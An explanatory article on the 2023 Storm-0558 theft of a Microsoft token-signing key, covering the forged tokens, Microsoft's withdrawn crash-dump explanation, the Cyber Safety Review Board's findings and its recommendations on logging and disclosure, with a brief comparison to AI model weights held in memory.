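# The Storm-0558 theft of a Microsoft signing key: the suspected crash dump, the missing logs, and AI model weights in memory

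## The 2023 breach and the stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 and placed in China read email in accounts that Microsoft hosted for governments, organisations and private individuals around the world. The group had a Microsoft signing key, a secret number used to sign login tokens, so it did not need its victims' passwords. A token is a piece of data that proves to a service that its holder has logged in. The group used the key to forge tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted as real. Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. It first thought the key had most probably come from a crash dump, but later said it had found no crash dump containing the key.

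The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector security specialists, gathered evidence for the review from 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

Companies that build AI models have a similar secret to protect in their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A copy of the weights is enough to run the model. Like a signing key, the weights are in a computer's memory while in use, and software that saves memory to a file can copy them.

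### How a service checks a token

When someone signs in to an application through Microsoft, the login system creates a token with information about the user. It signs the token with a private key and sends it to the application, as Microsoft explains in its developer documentation. Microsoft publishes the matching public key and tells developers to have their applications verify each token's signature against it.

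The stolen key, which came to be known as the 2016 key, was of a common type called RSA. The published half of an RSA key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the secret half is a third number, d. To sign a token, the login system reduces its text to a number h and computes s = h^d mod n, the remainder when h^d is divided by n. The application computes s^e mod n and accepts the signature if the result is h. Anyone can check a signature with the published numbers, but computing s without d is beyond any practical computer for numbers of the size in use.

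The login system requires the password, and any second factor such as a code from a phone, before it issues a token. The email service receives only the token, so a thief with the private key can write a victim's name into a token, sign it and get into the victim's account without a password. When CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tried to recreate the attack, the Board reports that CISA could imitate the later steps but could not forge a token because it did not have the key.

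### From first access to revocation

In its first public notice, on July 11, Microsoft (2023) dated the start of the intrusion to May 15. The true start may be earlier, since Microsoft worked from logs it normally kept for only 30 days. The US State Department detected the intrusion first. On June 15 its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day an alert rule they had written went off several times. They contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday, and by Monday they knew that an intruder had read six accounts, some belonging to staff who were preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. Seven more compromised State accounts were found later, one through a rented server that investigators had seized.

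In a technical analysis of July 14, Microsoft (2023) said its investigators had at first wrongly assumed that the group was stealing properly issued tokens, probably with malware on customers' devices. Acting on similar advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices from victims, which did not help. Microsoft's analysts then found that the login data in the email system did not match any token the company had a record of issuing, which meant that someone else was making the tokens. They suspected a stolen enterprise key, the kind that signs tokens for organisations, but found the signature of a consumer-account key created in 2016.

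The group was easy to follow because it signed enterprise tokens with a consumer key. No Microsoft system does this, so every request with such a token came from the group, and Microsoft could search for these requests across its services.

The published dates for shutting off the key do not agree. The Board has Microsoft invalidating it on June 24, yet discovering only on or about June 26 that the group was using a stolen key at all. For the earlier date it cites Microsoft's July 14 analysis and a source it does not name. But the dates that Microsoft gives in that analysis are later:

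- June 26: Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's email, stopped renewing the tokens that the group was using.
- June 27: Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the 2016 key in Outlook Web Access.
- June 29: Microsoft finished replacing the key.
- July 3: Microsoft blocked the key for all affected consumer customers.

CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) also puts the blocking before the replacement, though the two agencies relied on Microsoft for that order. Archived copies of Microsoft's published key lists are better evidence. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, a July 2023 analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the old key disappeared from the lists between June 27 and July 5. That range fits Microsoft's own dates but not June 24, unless June 24 refers to some earlier, partial measure. Once the key no longer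 worked, the group tried and failed to make new tokens with it, then turned to phishing.

Telling the victims took longer. Microsoft warned a British organisation on June 19, the US Commerce Department on June 23 and individuals from about July 4. Some recipients mistook the warnings for spam. Don Bacon, a member of the House of Representatives, got an email asking him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. He learned what had happened from the FBI a month later. The FBI eventually notified every account owner it could identify.

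### The victims and the group

The final count was 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft's first public figure was about 25 organisations. The best-known victims were Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China; Daniel Kritenbrink, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia; and Bacon, who sat on the House Armed Services Committee and belonged to the Taiwan caucus. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Outside the United States, the Board counted four government bodies, three private organisations and four educational ones. Nobody has published the total number of emails taken, and the number taken from British accounts is unknown.

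These figures are small given that the group could have accessed essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft believes the group held back on purpose, weighing what it wanted to read against the risk of detection.

Microsoft attributed the campaign to a China-based group with moderate confidence, and noted that the group kept Chinese office hours. Microsoft has called the group Antique Typhoon since August 2024. Google told the Board that it had linked at least one entity tied to the group to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The Board also reports a link between the group and the 2011 theft of secret keys for RSA's SecurID login codes. China's embassy in Washington denied any involvement in the 2023 breach.

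### Why an old consumer key opened government mail

Two failures made the stolen key so useful to the attackers. The first was that it still worked. Companies normally replace, or rotate, signing keys on a schedule so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. Microsoft's enterprise login system did this automatically, but in its consumer system, whose design is more than 20 years old, staff had to rotate keys by hand and rarely did. Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether after a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had no alert to warn staff about old keys. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but told the Board that unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems had delayed the removal.

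Wiz recovered the certificate that Microsoft had published with the key. It was dated April 5, 2016 and expired on April 4, 2021. Its thumbprint, a short code that identifies a certificate, matched the one Microsoft had listed for the stolen key, so there is little doubt that Wiz had the right certificate. After it expired, the public half of the key stayed on Microsoft's lists of trusted keys for two more years, and applications that relied on those lists kept accepting signatures made with the key. Microsoft called the key "inactive", meaning only that its own systems were no longer supposed to sign with it.

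An old consumer key should still have opened only consumer mail, because consumer and enterprise accounts have separate login systems with separate keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gives the company's explanation of how this barrier failed. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing both sets of keys at one shared address, for applications that served both kinds of customer. A valid signature shows only that some Microsoft key signed the token, so an application that reads the shared list must also check that the key belongs to the login system listed as the token's issuer. Microsoft documented this requirement, but the software library it gave developers checked only the signature.

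In 2022 Microsoft's mail systems moved to the shared list. Their developers assumed that the library did all the validation, so they did not add the missing check. From then on, the mail systems would accept a token that named a State Department employee and carried a valid consumer signature. The group therefore could not have used this flaw to get into enterprise mail before 2022, even if it already had the key.

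A design flaw in Outlook Web Access helped the group maintain access. After getting in with a forged token, the group asked an internal interface for another token that gave access to Exchange Online. The interface accepted tokens it had issued earlier as grounds for issuing new ones, so the group could keep renewing its access.

If Microsoft's key rotation had worked, or an alarm had flagged old keys, the 2016 key would no longer have been valid by 2023. The issuer check, had it been in place, would have kept the attackers out of the State and Commerce departments. Neither failure explains how the key was stolen.

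### What else the key could have opened

Microsoft said in July 2023 that it had seen forged tokens only in Outlook.com, its consumer email service, and in Outlook Web Access. Wiz investigated which applications would have trusted the key. Its researchers searched for the 2016 key in old copies of the public key lists that Microsoft publishes for each type of application. They concluded that only applications using version 2.0 of Microsoft's login protocol were exposed, and that exposure among those depended on who could sign in.

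| Who can sign in to the application | Would it have accepted tokens forged with the 2016 key? |
|---|---|
| Personal Microsoft accounts only | Yes. This includes the consumer side of Outlook, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, and outside applications with a "login with Microsoft" button |
| Personal accounts and accounts from any organisation | Yes for personal accounts; for organisational accounts too if the developer had left out the issuer check |
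| Accounts from any organisation, no personal accounts | Only if the developer had pointed the application at the shared key list by mistake |
| Accounts from one organisation | No |

Wiz estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable. Revoking the key did not necessarily protect all of them, because some applications keep a local copy of the key list and would trust the old key until they refreshed it. An intruder who had already got in might also have set up another way to return.

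A Microsoft spokesperson said in The Record's *Microsoft disputes report that Chinese hackers could have accessed suite of programs* that many of the claims in Wiz's post were "speculative and not evidence-based". In a milder follow-up statement, Microsoft said the scenarios were hypothetical and that it had not observed them in the wild. Wiz replied that Microsoft's own security response team had reviewed the post before publication. Shir Tamari, who wrote the post, said in CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted* that Microsoft's engineers had corrected parts of the analysis and "eventually they approved everything". Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the findings "unimpeachable".

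Wiz's technical claim has held up well. In September Microsoft confirmed that its library had lacked the issuer check, and the Board later agreed that the key could have given access to other applications, both Microsoft's and third parties'. None of this contradicts Microsoft's statement that it saw no wider use. Microsoft told the Board it was confident of this because it had analyzed logs extensively and tracked the group directly. That is some evidence about Microsoft's own services, at least as far back as the logs go, but much weaker evidence about other companies' applications. A forger can sign tokens on a private computer without leaving any trace at Microsoft, and few applications record which key signed the tokens they receive. In *Storm-0558 Update*, written that September, Wiz was still asking whether Microsoft had the logs to rule out forged tokens in other services.

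### Where the key was kept

The consumer signing system ran in Microsoft's production environment, the set of restricted systems that run its live services and hold their secrets. Staff who work there need background checks, dedicated accounts, secured workstations and hardware login devices, and they cannot use email or browse the web from inside it. Under company policy, keys should never leave this environment.

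Microsoft's engineers studied faults in a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet and where people used email and the web. The key might have reached this environment from the signing system in a crash dump. A crash dump is a copy of some or all of the memory of a program or system, saved when it fails so that engineers can find out why. If the signing key was in memory at that moment and nothing removed it, the dump would contain a working copy of the key.

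No one has proven that this happened to the 2016 key. An access log, which records who or what read a protected item and when, might have settled the question, but Microsoft has no log of the key leaving.

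## What Microsoft said about the crash dump, and what it corrected

In mid-July 2023 Microsoft said it did not know how Storm-0558 had got the 2016 key, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks*. (MSA stands for Microsoft account, the consumer login.) On September 6 Microsoft published a post that traced the key from a system crash in April 2021 to the hackers and stated that the technical investigation "has concluded". On March 12, 2024, it added a correction at the top of the same page, in which it said it had not found a crash dump containing the key and changed its account of several other steps.

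### The chain of events in the September 2023 post

Microsoft said that a process crashed in April 2021 in the system that signed tokens for consumer accounts, leaving a crash dump. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove secrets from crash dumps, but according to the post, a race condition left the signing key in this one.

A race condition is a fault that depends on timing. Computer Weekly described it as two processes or threads trying to use the same resource at the same time. Microsoft has not published how its own race condition worked, but a hypothetical example is a program in which one routine blanks out the keys in a memory snapshot while another writes the snapshot to disk. If the second routine writes the data before the first has blanked out the keys, the file will contain them. The program can run correctly thousands of times before this happens, so testing often misses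 this type of fault.

Microsoft's checks then did not detect the key in the dump. Believing the file was clean, staff moved it from the production environment to the debugging environment, which Microsoft called consistent with its standard debugging processes. Credential scanning there, an automated search for passwords and keys that should not be in files, also missed the key. Some time after April 2021, Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment. A Microsoft spokesperson said in TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* that the group had used token-stealing malware.

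Microsoft wrote that it had no logs with specific evidence of the last step, the theft of the key, because of its log retention policies, which limit how long it keeps logs. It called theft from the dump "the most probable mechanism".

That hedge applied only to the last step. Microsoft introduced its account of the crash with "Our investigation found" and its account of the dump being moved with "We found". In three places, it described a fault and added in brackets that it had corrected it. A reader would naturally have assumed that Microsoft had the dump and had seen the key in it.

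The spokesperson was vaguer about what had gone wrong. When TechTarget asked whether a vulnerability in a Microsoft product had caused the race condition, the spokesperson said it had not, and that "issue" in the post meant things such as misconfiguration, operator errors or unintended side effects of other actions. Microsoft declined to say whether the group might have taken anything else from the debugging environment.

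### How the press reported it

Several outlets reported Microsoft's most probable explanation as established fact. The day after the post, Help Net Security's *How Chinese hackers got their hands on Microsoft's token signing key* (2023) said the mystery "has been explained". ITPro's *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks* omitted both the words "most probable" and the missing logs. SecurityWeek's *Crash Dump Error* included both, but well below a headline and opening that treated the stolen dump as settled. TechTarget's report also placed the caveat low in the article, after an opening sentence in which Microsoft "confirmed" that the key came from its own network.

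The journalists were mostly following Microsoft's wording, which was firm everywhere except at the end. Wiz read the post more carefully at the time. It praised Microsoft's openness but wrote that the post "raises as many questions as it answers", and it labelled its own diagram of the theft an "estimated attack flow".

TechTarget added a note on Microsoft's correction to its article in April 2024 but left the headline and opening sentence unchanged. By that September, when Microsoft published its first progress report on its security overhaul, TechTarget was describing the crash dump as a theory that Microsoft did not have enough evidence to prove. The ITPro and SecurityWeek articles carry no correction.

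### What changed in March 2024

The table compares the addendum with the original post. The last column shows the status of each claim, given what Microsoft told the Board.

| Step | Post of September 6, 2023 | Addendum of March 12, 2024 | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signing system crashes in April 2021 | Stated as a finding | No change | Microsoft's word only; it has published no records of the crash |
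| The key gets into the crash dump | A race condition let it in | Microsoft has found no dump containing the key; the race condition did not affect this | Finding and explanation both withdrawn |
| Checks on the dump miss the key | Stated as fact; fault corrected | No change | Inferred; depends on the key having been in a dump |
| The dump moves to the debugging environment | It moved, consistent with standard process | Moving dumps was "not prohibited", so it could have happened; the race condition affected whether a dump could leave | Reduced from a finding to a possibility |
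| Credential scanning misses the key | Stated as fact; fault corrected | Scanning has limitations, and Microsoft will address them as it discovers them | Inferred; the claim of a complete fix no longer stands |
| The group takes over an engineer's account | Stated as fact | Kept | The best-supported step |
| The group takes the key through that account | "Most probable mechanism"; no logs | Kept, as part of a "leading hypothesis" | Inferred |

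Without the dump, most of the middle of the chain has no independent support. Nobody can know that redaction failed on a file, or that two rounds of checks missed a key in it, without having seen the file. Microsoft seems to have assumed that the key got out this way and inferred that each of these safeguards must have failed. That is a reasonable way to build a hypothesis, but Microsoft had presented the failures as findings.

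The missing dump does not disprove the story either. Staff could have deleted a file from April 2021 long before June 2023, when Microsoft learned that someone had stolen the key. Microsoft told the Board that it had widened its investigation to search for the 2016 key across its network, and that the search was still under way. But Microsoft has said that its scanning tools have limits, so a failed search is only weak evidence that no such file existed.

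Microsoft's correction, "We have not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material", could mean either that Microsoft found the April 2021 dump and saw that the key was not in it, or that it never found the dump. An intact dump without the key would be strong evidence against the crash-dump explanation, but we could conclude very little from a missing one. Microsoft has not said which is the case.

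Microsoft also made its earlier position sound more tentative than it had been. The addendum said the September post had stated that the group's access "may have resulted" from a crash dump. The original account of the theft did not use the word "may". It said the key had "leaked to the corporate environment in the crash dump", and used the words "most probable" at the end.

In September, Microsoft said that a race condition had let the key survive redaction. In March, it wrote that the race condition had affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment. This correction removed the only reason Microsoft had given for the key's being in a dump. Microsoft did not offer another explanation for how the key could have got past redaction, or say whether the redaction software would have recognised it. It did not update the list of repairs at the bottom of the page, which still includes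 fixing the race condition "that allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps".

Microsoft's revised account of the race condition is also hard to reconcile with its revised account of moving dumps. If staff were free to take dumps out of the production environment, the race condition should not have determined whether one could leave. One guess is that an automatic control normally blocked some dumps and the race condition allowed one through. Microsoft says its debugging process now prohibits taking such material out of production.

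Microsoft did not make the same correction in its other main post on the attack, the technical analysis of July 2023. In a note there dated September 2023, Microsoft wrote that it "has completed a comprehensive technical investigation" into how the group acquired the key. In March 2024, it wrote in the addendum that its investigations were ongoing. Microsoft edited the technical analysis that August to add the group's new name, but left the old note in place.

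### The engineer's account

Microsoft has given a detailed history of only one step, the takeover of the engineer's account. It told the Board that the engineer had worked for Affirmed Networks, a 5G networking company that Microsoft bought in April 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 targeted the engineer for their expertise and broke into their device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on the compromised device. The group captured a login token and replayed it to enter the corporate network as the engineer.

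Microsoft placed this intrusion between April and August 2021, which roughly fits the September post. It found that the group had opened various documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. It judged that the group was looking for information about identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft also believes the group reached sensitive authentication and identity data.

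All of this makes it plausible that the group would have taken a signing key if it had come across one, but it does not show that the group took one. Microsoft told the Board that it had no direct evidence linking the 2021 intrusion to the 2023 one. It connected them because it knew of no other time when Storm-0558 had broken into its network.

This is an argument by elimination, so its reliability depends on how well Microsoft detects this group's intrusions. Microsoft's record is mixed, since the State Department, rather than Microsoft, detected the 2023 intrusion. An earlier or later break-in that Microsoft never detected would not be on its list.

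The Board wrote that Microsoft "had only theorized" that the crash dump scenario was technically feasible "in the 2016 timeframe". The Board does not explain that date, which is puzzling because Microsoft had placed the crash in 2021. It may refer to the age of the key or of the signing software. The Board also determined that Microsoft had no evidence or logs showing that the key was ever in a crash dump, so much more evidence was missing than the one log Microsoft had admitted to lacking in September.

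### The hypothesis that survived

In the addendum, Microsoft said its "leading hypothesis" had not changed. Microsoft still believed that operational errors led to key material leaving the secure signing environment, and that Storm-0558 then accessed it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineering account.

This claim is much broader than the story in the original post, and it does not mention a crash, a dump, April 2021 or a race condition. The key could have left in some other diagnostic file, meaning any file made to investigate a fault. For example, an engineer might have saved the memory of a running process to find out why it was slow, or copied a configuration file that included the key. The date is also uncertain, because Microsoft created the key in 2016 and a copy could have been in the debugging environment for years before the group got into the corporate network.

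The crash dump story is one way the leading hypothesis could be true, so the hypothesis is at least as likely as the story and could be true even if the story is false. But the hypothesis is harder to test. The story involved a particular file from a particular month, which investigators could look for and open. Finding any copy of the key in the debugging environment would strongly support the hypothesis, but Microsoft has not reported finding one, and a failed search could always be explained by deleted files or poor scanning.

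The hypothesis would be wrong if the group had broken into the signing system itself, or if an insider had handed over the key. Microsoft told the Board that it had found no evidence of either, and that it considered an insider unlikely. It examined both possibilities while working through 46 hypotheses about the theft. "Leading" means that Microsoft ranks this hypothesis above the others, but it has not published a probability or explained how it ranked them.

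### Statements since March 2024

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security on June 13, 2024. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), he accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. The questions about the cause came up at the hearing itself. Tech Policy Press published a lightly edited record of it, *TRANSCRIPT* (Miller, 2024).

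Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, asked why Microsoft had taken six months to correct the September post, a delay the Board had also criticised. Smith said he had asked his staff the same question. They told him that what changed was "a theory, a hypothesis about the cause of the intrusion", and that the change gave nobody useful information to act on. Higgins replied that the answer did not encourage trust. Smith later conceded to another member that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few".

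The staff's reasoning is weak because, although Microsoft's customers may have had nothing to do differently, other companies that guard signing keys could have learned from the correction. Microsoft had told them in its September post that a race condition put the key in the dump and that it had fixed the race condition. Anyone who then checked their own systems for a similar redaction fault was relying on an explanation that Microsoft knew was wrong. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised this soon after publishing the post.

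Later in the hearing Smith was less cautious. Dale Strong, a Republican from Alabama, asked about the danger of the group having been inside Microsoft's systems for so long. Smith answered that some people had assumed that, because the Chinese "had acquired this key in 2021", they must have had access for two years. He thought they had instead stored the key until they were ready to use it, knowing that its use would probably be discovered quickly. He did not question the 2021 date, although it rests on the same unproven link to the engineer's account. Storing the key would fit the timing of the flaw in enterprise mail, which dates only from 2022, but so would a theft in 2022 or 2023.

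Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said in his opening statement that "we still do not know how the threat actor accessed" the key, and Smith did not claim otherwise. At the end of the hearing, Thompson asked whether Microsoft would be open with customers about its investigations of cyber incidents and their root causes. Smith said it would, as long as doing so did not give sensitive information to adversaries.

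Microsoft's most recent known statement on the cause of the theft is in *Securing our future*, an April 2025 progress report on its security overhaul. The report described new protections for Microsoft's signing keys and said that they help against "the attack vectors that we suspect the actor used" in 2023. It did not name those vectors or mention a crash dump. As of December 2026, Microsoft has not publicly established how Storm-0558 got the key.

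## What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

The Cyber Safety Review Board did not learn how Storm-0558 got the 2016 key. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced the Board's review of the breach on August 11, 2023, and the report is dated March 20, 2024. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, that the company's "security culture was inadequate", and that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

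### How the Board worked

Twelve members took part in the review. Eight were federal officials, from agencies including the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The other four worked for a bank, a telecommunications company, a policy institute and a nonprofit security organisation. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023), members were unpaid for this work, and the Board had $3.2 million and the equivalent of seven full-time staff.

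The Board took evidence from 20 organisations, in briefings and in writing. The State and Commerce departments, both victims, described what they had seen. The FBI, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described their investigations, and Google, Amazon and Oracle explained how they protect their login systems. From November 2023, Microsoft briefed the Board in person and by video, and answered written questions.

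All of them cooperated voluntarily. CISA's FAQ page *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) confirmed that the Board had no subpoena power, so it could not order anyone to testify or hand over records. It could not regulate or punish companies either. The Biden administration supported a bill that would let the Board subpoena information it could not get voluntarily, with only the federal members voting on the use of this limited power. But at the June 2024 House hearing on the breach, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, pointed out that the Board still had no basis in statute and could get only what companies chose to provide.

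The charter also required the Board to get written consent from whoever controlled non-public information before publishing it. Microsoft therefore presumably agreed to the release of its own admissions, and readers cannot tell what, if anything, the Board left out.

About a quarter of the report's 179 footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized". In the passages on the theft of the key and the 2021 intrusion, the only sources the Board names are Microsoft's briefings, written answers and web pages. The Board also cites an anonymous source twice in those passages, once alongside Microsoft on how the group entered the corporate network and once on the possibility that the group took other keys.

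The Board could check Microsoft's account of the email thefts against evidence from others. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had entered its mailboxes on June 21, 2023, but audit logs later dated the first access to June 6. The FBI and CISA also had a copy of the disk from a server the group had rented. But no outside witness could have seen what happened inside Microsoft's signing system or debugging environment. The Board relied on briefings and written answers for those, and it describes no inspection of Microsoft's systems.

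The Board's statement that Microsoft had no evidence for the crash dump is based on what Microsoft told it. I think this admission is believable because it was against Microsoft's interest. The company had already published the crash-dump story, and a dump containing the key would have proved it right. Microsoft's denials of more embarrassing routes, such as a break-in at the signing system itself, deserve more caution. The Board could not check them independently, though it believed that Microsoft had answered all its questions as well as it could.

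### Forty-six hypotheses

Microsoft began investigating overnight on June 26, 2023, after it realised that someone was signing tokens with its key. Staff from its incident-response, threat-intelligence and security teams drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, of which the Board mentions only a few. One was that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it. Another was that the group had a quantum computer powerful enough to derive the private key from the public key, though no machine known in 2023 could do that.

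Microsoft gave each hypothesis to a team, which had to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened now. This was sensible because a team could close off a route without knowing whether the thief had used it, but the method does nothing about routes that nobody thought of. Microsoft has not published its list of hypotheses or said how many of the teams succeeded. Nine months after the discovery, it told the Board that the work was still going on.

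By then Microsoft had no evidence or logs showing that the key had been in a crash dump or had left in one, and no other sign that anyone had moved it improperly. According to the Board, Microsoft came to consider the crash-dump theory no more probable than its other theories. The Board cites no source for this claim, and Microsoft has not said it publicly.

It is compatible with the "leading hypothesis" in Microsoft's March 2024 addendum, a hypothesis that did not depend on a crash dump. The Board was still dissatisfied with the addendum because Microsoft had not retracted its claim that a crash dump was a likely cause.

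The Board also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys and sensitive data. CISA had raised the same concern after reviewing Microsoft's public statements, which it thought left open whether the attackers could have reached internal servers or more key material. Microsoft replaced its other signing keys in the summer of 2023. Once services stopped trusting the old keys, stolen copies would have been useless for forging new tokens, but replacing the keys would not undo any theft of documents or source code.

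### Why the Board blamed Microsoft

The Board did not need to know the route to find Microsoft at fault. Much of its case rested on what a thief could do with the key after stealing it, and on what other cloud companies had done to limit that damage. The most important comparisons were with three competitors:

| Company | What it told the Board it does | What this means for a thief with a signing key |
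|---|---|---|
| Google | Records each credential in a database when it issues it, wherever possible, and rotates keys automatically | A forged token has no matching record, and a stolen key soon expires |
| Amazon Web Services | Derives narrow signing keys from each user's own credentials and signs each request for one specific action | One stolen signing key cannot open every customer's account |
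| Oracle | Gives each customer a separate key pair for signing requests | A stolen key works for one customer only |

Google's approach would have addressed the 2023 attack most directly. Microsoft's email service accepted tokens Microsoft had never issued, and checking them against a record of issued tokens would have exposed them. The Board acknowledged that this check does not work for outside companies' applications that rely on a cloud provider's login system. It also described a less demanding safeguard, in which a provider includes a private detail in its real tokens and raises an alarm when a token lacks it. A careful forger might notice the detail and copy it.

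According to the Board, each of the protections it recommended was already in use by at least one major provider, and any of them would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. The companies were describing their own security to an inquiry into a rival, and the Board does not report testing their claims. Their accounts are still good evidence that better designs were feasible, and some of these companies had been working on the problem since Operation Aurora in 2009. Microsoft had the same warning but left one key able to sign tokens for all its consumer customers.

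### The 2021 intrusion

Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 by replaying the login token of an engineer from Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before Microsoft bought the company. The replay succeeded because Microsoft used bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The group did not need a signing key for this because Microsoft had issued the token.

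Microsoft completed the purchase on April 23, 2020, but told the Board that the intrusion took place between April and August 2021, at least 11 months later. The Board does not explain the gap. The group may have waited, the engineer may not have connected the device until later, or Microsoft's records may not show earlier access.

Microsoft believes the group chose this engineer for their expertise in 5G. If so, it was probably after 5G technology and got into Microsoft partly by luck. It later searched for material on identity systems and Azure. Google saw similar behavior from the group behind Operation Aurora, which wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it and how the companies managed their keys. The similarity is good evidence of what Storm-0558 wanted in 2021, but not of what it found.

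Microsoft's failure to notice the compromised laptop was one of the Board's seven reasons for calling the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft said that, depending on the risk, it uses monitoring tools to check whether a company it is buying has been hacked, and that its auditors may follow up afterwards. The Board does not say whether Microsoft did any of this at Affirmed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded "an inadequacy" in how the company had vetted acquisitions, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's official transcript of its hearing.

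Microsoft had no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the 2023 one. It linked the two because it knew of no other intrusion by Storm-0558. Microsoft failed to detect the compromised laptop in 2021, which is another reason to doubt that it would have noticed every intrusion.

The argument also depends on Storm-0558 having stolen the key itself. Microsoft told the Board that Storm-0558 has affiliates and partnerships, so another group could have taken the key and passed it on. In that case, a search through Storm-0558's past intrusions would not find the theft, even if Microsoft's list of them was complete.

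Before March 2024, the crash-dump account seemed to support a link between the 2021 intrusion and the key theft, because Microsoft dated both the crash and the start of the intrusion to April 2021. Without a dump, there is no evidence that the key was ever anywhere the engineer's account could reach. A record of that account opening a file containing the key would confirm the link. The intrusion is still the best lead that Microsoft has disclosed, and investigating it first would be reasonable. I would not put much weight on it as an explanation, because its main support is that Microsoft knows of no alternative.

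### The dispute over the uncorrected post

Microsoft told the Board early in the review that the errors in its September 2023 post were "not material". In November it admitted that the post was inaccurate and that it had realised this soon after publishing it. It said it was considering an update but had not decided when to publish one.

When the Board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that explaining how it was considering changes to its public statements would reveal legally privileged advice, and that it would keep assessing whether to update the post once the investigation was complete. On March 5, 2024, Microsoft wrote that an update would come "in the near future". It published the addendum a week later, although its investigation was still under way. The Board attributed the correction partly to its own repeated questions.

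The Board does not explain what Microsoft meant by "not material". In the November interview, Microsoft stressed that its figures for the number of customers affected and the depth and timing of the intrusion had not changed. On a narrow view, then, customers had no more stolen email to worry about than before. Smith later defended the delay to Congress on similar grounds.

The Board disagreed because customers had used the post to judge whether Microsoft's cloud was safe. It wrote that "the loss of a signing key through unknown means is far more significant" than a loss the company can explain. A company that knows how a thief got in can close that route, check whether anyone else used it, and list the other secrets within reach. If it doesn't know, it can't be sure that any of its repairs closed the right route.

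Suppose a company fixes the faults described in a theory that has, to use a made-up number, a one-in-three chance of being true. If none of those fixes blocks the other routes, there is a two-in-three chance that the real route is still open. Customers who think the theory is established will believe the risk is close to zero. Microsoft's customers were in roughly this position for six months, because Microsoft said in its September post how the key had leaked and that it had corrected the faults involved.

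The Board was right to reject the "not material" defence, because customers too could have acted on the truth. A government department could have moved its most sensitive correspondence elsewhere, paid for more monitoring, or asked Microsoft harder questions before renewing a contract.

### Recommendations on logs and disclosure

The Board made 25 recommendations. Smith told Congress that 16 applied to Microsoft, MeriTalk reported. Five of the Board's recommendations deal with missing records and the slow correction:

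- Recommendation 4: cloud providers should stop charging extra for detailed security logs. Logging "should be a core element of cloud offerings", with the basic tools that customers need to detect, prevent or measure an intrusion. The Board accepted that many customers would still need further analysis tools, including from other companies.
- Recommendation 5: all cloud providers should review their logging and forensics for login systems, and for anything else whose theft could compromise a whole environment, and revise them where appropriate. They should keep enough evidence to detect theft from these systems, log all access to the systems and to any private keys inside, and analyse those logs continuously. They should keep the logs for the whole time a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. For some high-value types of log, the Board thought at least ten years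 might be appropriate.
- Recommendation 10: providers should join a task force led by CISA to define and adopt a minimum standard for default audit logs. At a minimum, all access to customers' business data, including by the provider itself, should produce logs that the customer can see at no extra charge. Providers should keep these logs for at least six months by default.
- Recommendation 15: when they first investigate an incident, providers should tell US government agencies, customers and others with a stake "what they know as well as what they do not know".
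- Recommendation 16: providers should promptly correct significant factual errors in their public or customer statements as they discover them.

The two retention periods apply to different kinds of record. The six months in Recommendation 10 are for logs of customers' data, which the State Department used to detect the intrusion. Recommendation 5 covers records about the keys, which might have let Microsoft trace the theft. The Board explicitly tied that recommendation to Microsoft's inability to say how and when the group stole the key.

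A log of every access to a key would not record every way the key could be stolen. If software saves a server's memory to a file, it also copies any key held there without requesting it from the key system, and the log may contain nothing unusual. The requirement to detect theft from these systems is broader and could cover such files, but the recommendation does not mention crash dumps or other diagnostic files.

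The Board's recommendations were not binding. It asked CISA to check each year which of them the major providers were following and to publish the results, including the names of companies that refused to answer.

### Criticism of the Board

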